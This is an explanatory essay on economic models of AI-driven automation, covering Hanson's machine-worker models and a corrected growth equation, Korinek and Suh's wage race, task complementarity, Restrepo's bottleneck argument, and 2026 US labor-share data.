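| Output per person | 1 | 2.25 | ×2.25 |
| Machines per person | 1 | 27 | ×27 |

Each row is relative to its starting value. Wages fall by a quarter while output per person more than doubles. Wages fall unevenly. If human advantage rises at a steady proportional pace between the two jobs, wages are almost flat when machines do 25 percent of jobs and are falling 15 percent a year when machines do 75 percent.

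Slower growth would make the transition longer and harder on workers. If output per person grew at only 2.8 percent, the takeover would last almost six years and wages would fall by 61 percent, because the economy would have less new output to offset the lost jobs. A rising interest rate would have the opposite effect. If it climbed from 5 to 23 percent, as logarithmic utility implies for fast growth, machines would cost more to rent, the takeover would last about four years and eight months, and wages would fall by only 14 percent.

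### Growth while the border moves

Hanson assumes the 22 percent in the example instead of deriving it. The model can supply a figure, but his printed growth equation contains an error that anyone reproducing it needs to correct. Starting from the production function and holding the interest rate constant, the correct equation is

(1 − β − ρb) × g_Y = g_A + ρ(1 − b) × g_H + ρb × g + ρ × b′

where b′ is the fraction of all jobs that machines take over per year. This is the earlier growth equation with two changes. The product shares of people and machines now shift gradually as b rises, and the last term adds growth while the border is moving.

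Hanson's version also subtracts (α + γ) times the growth rate of a(b), and he concludes that a rapid rise in a(b) slows growth early on. That term does not follow from the production function if each job's advantage stays fixed over time. A person and a(b) machines do the border job equally well and cost the same, so handing the job over causes no sudden gain or loss. A steep rise in a(b) slows growth only because it slows the movement of the border.

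In the middle of Hanson's transition, machines do half of all jobs and are taking over another 12.5 percentage points a year. If ρ is 0.27, the sum of his shares for labor and ordinary computers, the corrected equation gives output growth of 25 percent at that point, close to the 22 percent that his example needs. The printed equation gives 5 percent.

The simplest model is a special case in which b jumps from 7 percent to 100 percent. The table covers the values in between, using Hanson's other parameters and assuming that the border has stopped moving and capital has fully adjusted.

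| Jobs done by machines | Output growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 25% | 8.4% | 8 years |
| 50% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 75% | 27% | 2.5 years |
| 100% | 45% | 18 months |

More than half the increase in growth comes after machines have taken over half the jobs. If automation stopped at 75 percent of jobs, the economy would still grow about six times as fast as before, but it would not reach the 18-month doubling time.

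### The rising sea and the plateau

The landscape in Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay illustrates this model. The height of the land at each point is a(θ), the water level is a(b), and the shore is the border job. A small rise in the water floods more land on a plateau than a large rise does on a steep coast.

The essay suggests that computers have so far been climbing a steep slope, displacing relatively few workers. In the transition equation, almost all of the 37.5 percent went into a rising a(b). The danger for wages is a plateau, a large group of jobs in which people have about the same advantage over machines. Hanson expects one if the cheapest smart machines are brain emulations, because a copy of a human brain should be about as good as a person at nearly everything. A machine that is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others would face a steeper slope.

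The next table repeats Hanson's transition for different slopes. In each row, output per person grows 2.25-fold every four years, although in the full model a flatter landscape would also speed up growth.

| Advantage of the 75th-percentile job over the 25th | Years for machines to go from 25% to 75% of jobs | Machines per person | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (a plateau) | 2 | ×9 | −50% |
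| 3 times | 4 | ×27 | −25% |
| 10 times | 6 | ×90 | +17% |
| 100 times | 10 | ×900 | ×2.7 |

The same fall in computer prices can therefore halve wages or nearly triple them. Wages stay the same when the ratio is about 6.5. Hanson chose the factor of three for illustration and offers no measurement of it, so his example is evidence that a fast takeover is possible, but not that it is likely.

No one can tell from the pace of automation so far how quickly machines will take over the remaining jobs. The equation depends only on the current rate at which machines take over jobs as they improve, and even if that rate is low, a small further improvement may let them take over many jobs at once. People might keep some jobs even after that, since rich customers may still want to be served by people. The essay gives gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing as examples.

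In the essay, growth speeds up partly because factories can make machine workers faster than people can be raised and educated. Hanson guesses that this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. But in his base case, being able to build workers multiplies growth by only about 1.5 if computer prices are constant.

### Separating hardware, software and education

So far the model has either ignored the costs of software and training or hidden them in general capital. Hanson's third model gives each its own place. In job θ, people contribute

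a × h^σ × e^(1−σ)

and machines contribute

m^σ × s^(1−σ)

where h is raw human labor, e is education and training, m is hardware and s is software. The exponent σ varies from job to job. Education, software and general capital all cost one unit of output per unit, while the price of hardware keeps halving.

The third model again has a single border job. Education and software cost the same, so any difference in cost between a person and a machine must come from raw labor and hardware. At the border this gives

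w = a(b)^(1/σ) × R

where w is now the wage of raw labor and R is the rent on hardware alone. Suppose a person is three times as productive as a machine in the border job, and raw labor does half the work, so that σ is 0.5. The wage is then nine times the hardware rent. Human advantage protects wages more strongly in jobs that rely heavily on education or software, because the employer saves on only part of the cost by choosing the machine.

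If a^(1/σ) has an upper limit, wages still eventually fall as fast as hardware prices. The growth equation also keeps its form if we again drop the mistaken term, which has a larger coefficient here. Hanson's production function gives software the weight 1 − σ, but his later definitions of the product shares give it the weight σ, so anyone programming the model has to change one of the two.

When software is separated from hardware, growth still speeds up sharply after full automation, but the new rate depends on the share of output that raw labor and hardware receive. With the base-case shares and general capital divided in two, raw labor and hardware together receive 27 percent of output, education and software 28 percent, and other capital 22 percent. Growth after full automation is then still 45 percent, a doubling time of 18 months. If raw labor and hardware receive only 10 percent,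 and education and software 45 percent, growth before the takeover is still 4.3 percent, but growth afterward is 19 percent, a doubling time of three and a half years.

That calculation assumes software does not get cheaper. Hanson suggests representing cheaper software by letting a(θ) fall over time, which lowers the whole landscape while the sea rises.

### Korinek and Suh's calibrated model

Korinek and Suh's 2024 model also ranks work by how hard it is for machines, but measures difficulty by the computing power a task requires. The ranking covers very small tasks, such as recognizing an expression on a student's face, and Korinek and Suh assume that the list of these tasks never changes. Hanson admits that he leaves out new kinds of jobs. Korinek and Suh answer that objection by treating a new job, such as writing prompts for AI systems, as a new combination of small tasks that people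 already did. If they are right, new jobs don't protect wages once machines can do all the small tasks.

An automation index rises over time, and either capital or people can do any task below it. A unit of capital replaces one person and, unlike Hanson's machines, never gets cheaper. Tasks also complement each other more strongly than in Hanson's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1.

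Automation affects wages in two opposing ways, which Korinek and Suh call the productivity effect and the displacement effect. The productivity effect raises wages because replacing scarce labor with plentiful capital increases output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The displacement effect lowers wages because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks, which makes each person's work less valuable. This crowding is mild at first but becomes severe when few tasks are left, so wages rise and then fall as automation proceeds.

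Their wage equation contains the same peak condition as Hanson's. While labor is scarce and general technology is constant, the wage is proportional to

((Y/L) × (1 − Φ))^(1/elasticity)

where Φ is the fraction of automated tasks and L is the number of people. The wage rises as long as output per person grows faster than the human share of tasks shrinks. An elasticity of 0.5 leaves the turning point where it was, but it doubles the speed at which the wage rises before the peak and falls after it.

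Saving matters more here than in Hanson's model, because investors need time to build the capital that keeps labor scarce. The calibration starts with 61 percent of tasks automated, 4.6 units of capital per person and a labor share of 66 percent. If the capital stock never grew, the wage would peak with 58 percent of tasks automated, so the economy would start slightly past that peak. At 82 percent, labor would no longer be scarce. People would do automated tasks alongside machines and earn the same as a unit of capital, even though 18 percent of tasks would still need a person.

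Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and saving. When there is always some work left that machines can't do, their parameters give three possible results:

| Unautomated tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Twice the rate of automation |
| 9% to 18% | Positive, but slower as automation speeds up |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse to the return on capital |

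Wages grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Below that pace, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

They also simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow about 2 percent a year forever. In the second, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth climbs to 18 percent a year. In the third, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three. The fourth has a burst of automation followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse but recover around the ninth year, when capital has grown enough to make labor scarce again.

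Wages in the 20-year scenario must eventually fall because the number of human tasks drops by the same amount each year, which is a growing share of the tasks that remain. The decline is 5 percent in the first year, 10 percent by the tenth and 20 percent by the fifteenth, and it eventually exceeds any steady growth rate of output. Wages in Hanson's model turn down for the same reason when human advantage is bounded. They then keep falling because machines keep getting cheaper, while wages in the 20-year scenario level off at what a unit of capital earns.

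In both models, wages can fall without gradual warning. Korinek and Suh work through an example with ten units of capital per person and tasks that are very strong complements. Wages rise ever faster until machines do 80 percent of tasks, start to fall at about 83 percent, and have lost 85 percent of their value by 91 percent.

### Which side of the peak the American economy is on

In Hanson's model labor's share of output is ρ(1 − b), so a falling labor share could mean that machines are taking over jobs. The American share fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A different measure, pay and benefits as a fraction of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the same quarter. Main Street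 Independent (2026) reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which less than half of American income went to workers.

Since 2000 the labor share has shrunk by an average of 0.7 percent a year. Wages can keep rising despite this because output per hour grows faster. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. But between the first and third quarters of 2026 the labor share fell from 53.7 to 52.7 percent, an annual pace of almost 4 percent. If that pace lasted, the economy would be past the peak in wages, but two quarters of data are too few to establish that it is.

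Wages are close to flat, and whether they are rising or falling depends on the measure. The 0.7 percent rise in real hourly pay mentioned earlier includes benefits. Real hourly earnings fell 0.7 percent over the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*, and did not change in October. *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3* (Chinn, 2026) reports that median weekly earnings also fell.

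If wages were flat because the economy had reached the top of Hanson's hump, output should be growing faster than it is. Machines that take over enough jobs to stop wages from rising also raise output. With his base-case parameters and machines doing 7 percent of jobs, output per person at the peak grows by about 6 percent a year under the corrected growth equation. Even if general capital kept growing at its old pace, the figure would be just under 4 percent. American output per hour is growing at about half that lower rate.

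Other explanations fit the timing better. The labor share held between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), which means much of its decline came before modern AI. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco argues the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Part of the lost share may be going to ordinary profits instead of to the owners of machines. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

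Employment figures are a weaker test, because in Hanson's model everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. Displaced people move to other jobs and accept lower pay. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department removed 78,000 from its counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment was only 4.0 percent, and employers had added 144,000 jobs the month before, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

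Averages could also hide that machines have begun taking over a few occupations. Reuters reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far but might already be replacing some, especially younger and less experienced ones. Hanson's model can't represent such differences between workers because everyone in it has the same abilities. When Korinek and Suh let abilities differ, a shrinking group of workers earns ever more while most workers' labor loses value.

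On balance, the data suggest that the United States has not passed the peak, though they can't show how far away it is. If real wages fell while output per hour grew by 4 to 6 percent, that would be much stronger evidence that the country had passed it.

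## Allowing for work that stays human

In the versions of the model so far, people compete with machines for almost every job. Hanson also considers an economy in which buyers want some services only from people, perhaps because being served by a person carries status. Suppose this human-only work keeps a product share of 0.05, a fifth of labor's original 0.25. Machines take over the other 0.20, which joins the 0.02 of ordinary computers. The growth formula then gives

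(1 + 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.22 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.22) = 8.7/0.28 = 31 percent a year

Output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. Wages change much more, because they now rise with output instead of falling with computer prices.

### The path of wages

Once everyone does human-only work, the wage is 0.05Y/H. If machines took over the other jobs overnight, the wage would drop to a fifth of its old level, because the same number of people would share a fifth of their former income. It would then grow as fast as output per person, about 30 percent a year (31 − 1.5), and return to its old level in 5.4 years.

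The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share kept by human-only work | Output doubles in | Wage just after the change | Wage growth per year | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 months | 4% of old level | 40% | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 27 months | 20% | 30% | 5.4 |
| 0.10 | 39 months | 40% | 20% | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 8 years | 80% | 7% | 3.1 |

Wages can drop overnight only if machines are already much cheaper than people when they become able to do the work. If employers switch to machines because the machines' price is falling, as in Hanson's simplest model, workers can stay in their old jobs for pay equal to the machines' rental cost and leave gradually. With a constant interest rate, the wage then reaches a low of about half its old level after two years and recovers after four and a half.

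Both calculations assume that fast growth starts at once. If output grew by only 14 percent a year, the pace at the start of the transition simulated earlier, a wage that had dropped to a fifth of its original level would take about 13 years to recover.

The formula also assumes that everyone displaced can do the remaining work, because it divides human-only income by the whole population H. If only half of them can, then after an overnight change that half earns two-fifths of the old wage and recovers in about three years, while the other half competes with machines for a wage that halves every two years. If only a fifth of people can do human-only work, their wage never falls, but the other four-fifths get none of the recovery.

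### Will buyers keep paying for people?

The recovery also depends on buyers accepting an ever larger price gap. In the example, the human wage rises by 30 percent a year while the cost of a machine worker falls by 35 percent, so the ratio doubles every 13 months. Ten years after the last person leaves the replaceable jobs, an hour of human work costs about 600 times as much as an hour of machine work. A constant product share means buyers still spend the same fraction of their income on human work.

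In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people increasingly want such services as they get richer. The essay cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the multiple is larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Imas also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more.

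The spending data are weaker evidence than they seem. Restaurants and schools employ people largely because machines can't yet do the work, so spending there doesn't show how much extra buyers would pay for a person if a machine could do the job. The print experiment isolates a taste for human work, but the premium was tiny compared with a 600-fold price gap. Imas claims only that this kind of work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labor's share of output will hold up.

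Some work could stay human for moral reasons. *What Will Remain for People to Do* suggests that certain decisions may require a person's moral judgment. Laws could protect such work even if buyers preferred a cheaper machine, though the work may employ few people.

### How jobs combine

The share is constant because Hanson assumes in every version of the model that jobs combine with an elasticity of substitution of one. This elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut the relative quantity of a task when its relative price rises by 1 percent. Below one, they cut so little that they spend a larger fraction of their money on the task. At one, the fall in quantity offsets the rise in price, so the fractions stay constant. Above one, spending moves to the cheaper task.

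The elasticity of substitution between tasks is separate from the one between people and machines. People and machines can be perfect substitutes within every task even when the tasks themselves are strong complements.

Take an economy with two equally important tasks, one that people do and one that machines do. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks and σ is the elasticity between them, output is

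Y = [½ X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂). The table holds the human task at one unit and increases the machine task.

| Amount of the machine task | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited machine work only doubles output. Any elasticity below one sets such a limit, which rises as the elasticity approaches one. The slower task also sets the long-run growth rate. If the machine task grows by 40 percent a year and the human task by 1 percent, output at first grows by 20.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth falls to 6 percent after five years and to under 2 percent after ten, because almost all spending has moved to the human task.

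Wages for human-only work still rise when the elasticity of substitution between that work and everything else is above one. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and the machine economy grows at Hanson's 45 percent a year. People's share of output shrinks toward zero, but their wages grow at half the rate of output per person, or about 22 percent a year. Wages hit a ceiling only if machines can substitute perfectly for people, at some fixed number of machines per person.

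### Growth limited by the hardest tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model automation with an elasticity of substitution below one. They start from William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-growing services expand. Growth may therefore depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

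In one model, capital does every automated task and people do the rest. Moving a task from people to machines lowers labor's share of output. But as capital accumulates, the automated tasks get cheaper, and because buyers don't want many more of them, spending shifts to the tasks that people still do, which raises labor's share. Which effect is larger depends on how fast machines take over new tasks.

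The two effects can balance. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year and there is no other technical progress, long-run growth equals that fraction divided by (1 − σ). With an elasticity σ of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives steady growth of 2 percent. In one simulation, labor still earns about two-thirds of output after machines have taken over nearly every task, because the few remaining human tasks have become so valuable.

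That balance requires some tasks to remain human and automation to be slow relative to saving, as in Korinek and Suh's race between the two. If machines take over the last human task, people are no longer essential to production. Growth then accelerates without limit as technology improves, because the model has no fixed factor such as land.

The case for this view rests on the history of farming, which was once the largest employer. When farming became vastly more productive, the sector shrank and the economy did not grow explosively. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that limit it.

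### How strongly do tasks complement each other?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They base this partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labor, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks because they also include labor replaced by automating more tasks.

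They also look at the share of income that computers earn. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one, cheaper computing would leave that share unchanged. In American private business it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing became far more abundant, which is what an elasticity below one predicts.

To see how much the elasticity matters, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a fraction s of spending, output rises by a factor of

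(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of output) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Everything except a final 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With an elasticity of one, all nine figures would be infinite. In the bottom row, Hanson's economy with a human-only share of 0.05 would pass the 3.6-fold limit in just over four years but take almost 30 years to reach 8,000-fold. An elasticity of 0.75 would therefore allow decades of very fast growth before the human-only tasks limited it.

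The formula keeps the number of people doing the remaining tasks constant, which leaves out the important possibility that more people take up those tasks. In Hanson's example, five times as many people do human-only work after the change. If only people do the final tasks, this increase can support five times as much output, raising the limit from 3.6-fold to 18-fold. Further growth would still depend on people becoming more productive.

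An elasticity of substitution below one between labor and general capital would also weaken Hanson's forecast for an economy with no human-only work. In his model, machine workers' share of output stays at a quarter however cheap they become. If labor and general capital were poor substitutes, that share would shrink as machine workers multiplied faster than factories and roads. Falling computer prices, which account for 41 of the 45 percentage points of growth, would then contribute less and less.

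Jones and Tonetti's historical results fit this picture but don't test it independently. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. But the calculation assumes the elasticity of 0.3, and they dated the automation of tasks by asking ChatGPT. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machine and human productivity growth falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year in machines' favor to at least 0.1.

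*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that AI complements the combination of skilled workers and equipment, but that AI's weight in production is still small. In *AI and Scale* (2026), which models the automation of visual tasks, the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation spreads, while labor's share of income first falls and then recovers. If this pattern holds generally, an elasticity measured early in the transition would overstate how easily machines can replace the remaining human work.

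### Why limiting tasks may not stay human

Restrepo asks what happens to a limiting task as computing power keeps growing, and reaches a different conclusion. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the amount of that work or its value also grows without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are possible examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising indefinitely. Restrepo suggests that hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

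Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do all bottleneck work. If people alone did such a task, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so its value would rise without limit. Restrepo assumes that computers can do any task at some finite cost and that computing power grows without bound, so the task's value must eventually exceed the cost of automating it.

In the two-task example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and 100 times as much machine work as human work, one more unit of the human task is worth 10,000 units of the machine task. Automating the human task is therefore worthwhile even if a machine needs 9,000 times as much effort to do it as to do its own task. A lower elasticity slows growth, but it also makes the remaining human work more valuable, which strengthens the incentive to automate it.

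Other economists dispute the assumption that a finite amount of computing power is enough to automate any task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical work is impossible to automate, and finds that human labor then remains necessary however much computing power exists. If computing power is limited, people can also keep tasks that could be automated but would need a very large amount of it.

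Hanson's human-only services depend on the same dispute. If they keep a constant share of total output, their value rises with output, so they count as bottleneck work. Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine but feel differently about one that combines the skills of the world's best therapists and is always available. If buyers would switch to machines once human service cost some multiple of the machine price, whether 50 or 5,000, wages would rise only until human service reached that multiple.

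People often reply that comparative advantage guarantees humans some work, because everyone gains when people specialize in what they do relatively best. Restrepo accepts that people can keep working, but this doesn't make their wages grow. When the computing side of the economy is much larger than the human side, computers do all the essential work too, and the cost of using them sets the price of human work.

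### Two different wage floors

In both Hanson's and Restrepo's models, a worker earns what the computers that could replace that worker would earn elsewhere. This wage halves every two years in Hanson's base case but settles at a constant level in Restrepo's model.

Suppose ten chips can replace a worker, and each chip would earn 3,000 dollars a year in another use, so the wage is 30,000 dollars. In Hanson's economy, each chip earns 1,500 dollars two years later, so the wage falls to 15,000. In the long run of Restrepo's model, each chip keeps earning 3,000 dollars no matter how many there are, so the wage stays at 30,000 while output grows with the number of chips.

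The difference comes from what else production needs, as it does with the two models' growth rates. In Restrepo's economy, chips can produce output without other inputs, so the billionth chip adds as much as the millionth. In Hanson's economy, chips multiply faster than the factories and land they work with, so each new chip adds less. Restrepo also assumes that the computing power a job requires eventually stops falling. If better software allowed five chips to do the work of ten, the wage would fall by half even in his model.

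Supplementary work does not pay more than the wage floor. People keep some of it because the computing power needed to automate it would earn more elsewhere than the work pays. If the pay rose above what the computing power could earn elsewhere, automation would become worthwhile. Labor's share of output therefore shrinks toward zero even if many people keep familiar jobs.

### Evidence that could separate the views

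It will take a long time to tell from growth figures whether some tasks will permanently stay human. When Jones and Tonetti extend historical patterns of automation into the future, economies with and without permanent human tasks grow almost identically for the next 75 years. Small effects from AI today are also weak evidence of a lasting limit. *Workflows and Automation* shows that automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones may barely raise output, because workers keep doing them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks then raises output more.

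Better estimates of the average elasticity would be of limited help. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that a present-day estimate for the whole economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. Machines might easily replace human labor in the first half of an economy's tasks but be unable to replace it in the last 5%.

A more informative test is whether the remaining human tasks are automated as they become more valuable. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks together, whereas businesses would direct research at the tasks that limit their output. If Coey is right, businesses should invest in automating a human task as its pay rises, and soon succeed. Repeated failures to automate highly paid tasks, despite heavy spending, would support Aghion and colleagues.

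Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario of the Jones and Tonetti version it discusses, largely because its author expects AI to be more general-purpose. But if AI could do most tasks and not a few essential ones, pay could rise for a time. Gans and Goldfarb, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), show that labor income can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks become more valuable, so rising pay would not prove that those tasks will stay human.

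The best test of buyers' preferences is a service in which machines already match people on quality. If customers kept spending the same fraction of their income on the human version as its price rose from 2 to 20 or more times the machine's, Hanson's constant share would look reasonable. If they switched to the machine at some price ratio, that ratio would estimate Restrepo's ceiling.

The rent on a fixed amount of computing power could show which of the two wage floors applies. In both models the rent can fall at first, but in Restrepo's it eventually levels off, while in Hanson's it keeps falling as long as computers get cheaper. The 2026 rise in rents for Nvidia's H100 chips doesn't show which floor applies, because a temporary shortage would also raise rents.

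## Letting technology respond to growth

In the models so far, general technology and computer prices improve at preset rates, even when the economy grows ten times faster than today's. An endogenous model lets those rates respond to growth. In his 1998 reply to Bailey, Hanson thought the simplest one to try was the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, so returns to capital don't diminish. The paper uses learning by doing instead.

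### The learning-by-doing equation

In this variation, general technology A rises with the economy's cumulative output raised to the power φ. (This φ is not the fixed share in the earlier calibration formula.) The computer price P falls with accumulated experience of computers, with exponent ψ. Both exponents are below one. Hanson's formula measures this experience by adding up the computers in use each year instead of the new ones, but on a steady path the two totals grow at the same rate.

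On such a path, accumulated output grows as fast as output itself, so

g_A = φ × g_Y

and computer prices fall at the rate

g = ψ × g_M

where g_M is the growth rate of the number of computers. Because computers receive a constant share of output while their price falls, their number grows at g_M = g_Y + g. Solving these last two equations together gives

g = ψ/(1 − ψ) × g_Y

Putting g_A and g into the base-case growth equation and collecting the g_Y terms gives Hanson's result:

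g_Y = α̃ × g_H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

Hanson writes that computer prices fall at ψ times the growth of output, but his growth equation follows only if they fall at ψ times the growth of computers. The equation fits the numbers. With output growing 4.3 percent and prices falling 34.7 percent a year, the relation as Hanson words it would need a ψ of about 8, although he requires it to be below one. Using ψ = 0.89 in that relation gives growth of only 1.6 percent a year, a doubling time of 43 years.

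Tying the price to computer production also makes more economic sense. In *Moore's Law and Learning-By-Doing*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2001) model the fall in computer prices as the result of learning within the computer industry. They fit their model to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers, and project that future productivity growth could perhaps be double that of the twentieth century.

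### Why one percentage point matters so much

Hanson chooses φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 to reproduce the base case before the switch. With this φ, each doubling of accumulated output raises general technology by about 17 percent. With this ψ, each doubling of accumulated computers cuts their price by 46 percent. Hanson then moves a little of labor's share from people to machines.

| Share of output that depends on people | Doubling time, preset technology | Doubling time, learning by doing |
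|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.247 | 15 years | 11 years |
| 0.244 | 14.5 years | 6 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.240 | 13.6 years | No steady path |

The table uses unrounded exponents, 0.2321 and 0.8894. With the rounded values printed in the paper, the fourth row comes to almost 15 months instead of 13.

Small shifts have large effects because the learning in computer production reinforces itself. If output growth rises by one percentage point, the number of computers grows one point faster. Prices then fall 0.89 points faster, so buyers add computers faster still. In total, growth in the number of computers rises by 1/(1 − ψ), or nine points. Each percentage point of output that shifts to machines therefore reduces the denominator of the growth equation by about nine points.

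The denominator is only 0.087 in the first row, so in the model all of today's growth comes from population growth, multiplied by labor's share and then by more than eleven. Moving 0.009 of output to machines reduces the denominator to 0.0056 and raises growth fifteenfold. At 0.240 the denominator is negative, so growth keeps accelerating and the formula no longer applies, as in the earlier case where the product shares summed to more than one.

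The calibration also gives a simple expression for how much of output machines can take over before the steady path disappears:

limit = α × g_H / (g_0 + g)

With Hanson's numbers, the limit is 0.25 × 1.5/39, or just under 1 percent of output. If population grew 0.9 percent a year instead of 1.5, the limit would be 0.6 percent. If population were constant, the limit would be zero, and any shift toward machines would start an endless acceleration. A forecast of the effects of machine intelligence should not depend so heavily on the human birth rate.

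Measured shares also move by this much for ordinary reasons. Jones and Tonetti report that computing's share of American business income rose by 0.6 percentage points in the late 1990s. A shift of that size takes the model from the first row of the table to the third. The share later fell again, and growth never came near a six-year doubling time.

The model doesn't predict that growth would have jumped in the 1990s, however, because learning responds slowly. At 4.3 percent growth, the economy's accumulated experience equals about 23 years of current output, so a few years of faster production add little to it. In a rough simulation with a constant interest rate, moving the share from 0.25 to 0.241 raises growth to about 6 percent after 20 years, and growth is still below 10 percent after a century. The model reaches the 13-month doubling time only in the remote future, and only if nothing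 else changes. Hanson had reason to leave this variation out of the main estimate, and its exact doubling times deserve little weight. The variation is more useful as a warning that the 18-month figure leaves out a potentially strong feedback.

### Technology that comes from research

Learning by doing makes progress a free by-product of production. If technology comes from deliberate research, machine workers could speed it up directly by working as researchers. In a standard model of this kind, which Trammell and Korinek use, the growth rate of technology is

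g_A = constant × N^λ × A^−η

N is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ shows how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and it is below one if they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent η shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. (Trammell and Korinek write it as β, which here already stands for general capital's share.)

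For g_A to stay constant, research effort must grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. That requires g_A = r × g_N, where g_N is the growth rate of research effort and r = λ/η. If r is one third, research effort must grow 3 percent a year for technology to improve by 1 percent a year.

As long as people do the research, effort can't outgrow the population forever. If capital can do it, effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with output, and output grows with technology. In the simplest case, where production still needs people and output is technology times population, this gives

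g_A = r × (g_A + g_H), which means g_A = r × g_H / (1 − r)

Automated research can sustain growth with a constant population only if r is at least one, that is, if η is no larger than λ. If r is greater than one, growth accelerates, and output would reach infinity in finite time if nothing outside the model stopped it. If r is less than one, automation speeds up steady growth but does not make it explosive.

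Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of r. The growth figures below are calculated from the formula, with an assumed population growth rate of 1 percent a year.

| Estimate | r | Technology growth, human research | Technology growth, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| Whole economy, constant researcher ability (Ekerdt and Wu) | 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
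| Software efficiency (Eth and Davidson) | Above 1 | – | Accelerates |
| Semiconductors | About 5 | – | Accelerates |

Ekerdt and Wu's figure is higher because they argue that researchers' average ability fell as research absorbed more of the population. Machine researchers would avoid this decline, since a laboratory can run many copies of its best model. The semiconductor figure comes from comparing Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip efficiency, with growth in the number of people working on it. That number grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. The comparison leaves out any gains chipmakers got from progress in other industries, so the figure may be too high.

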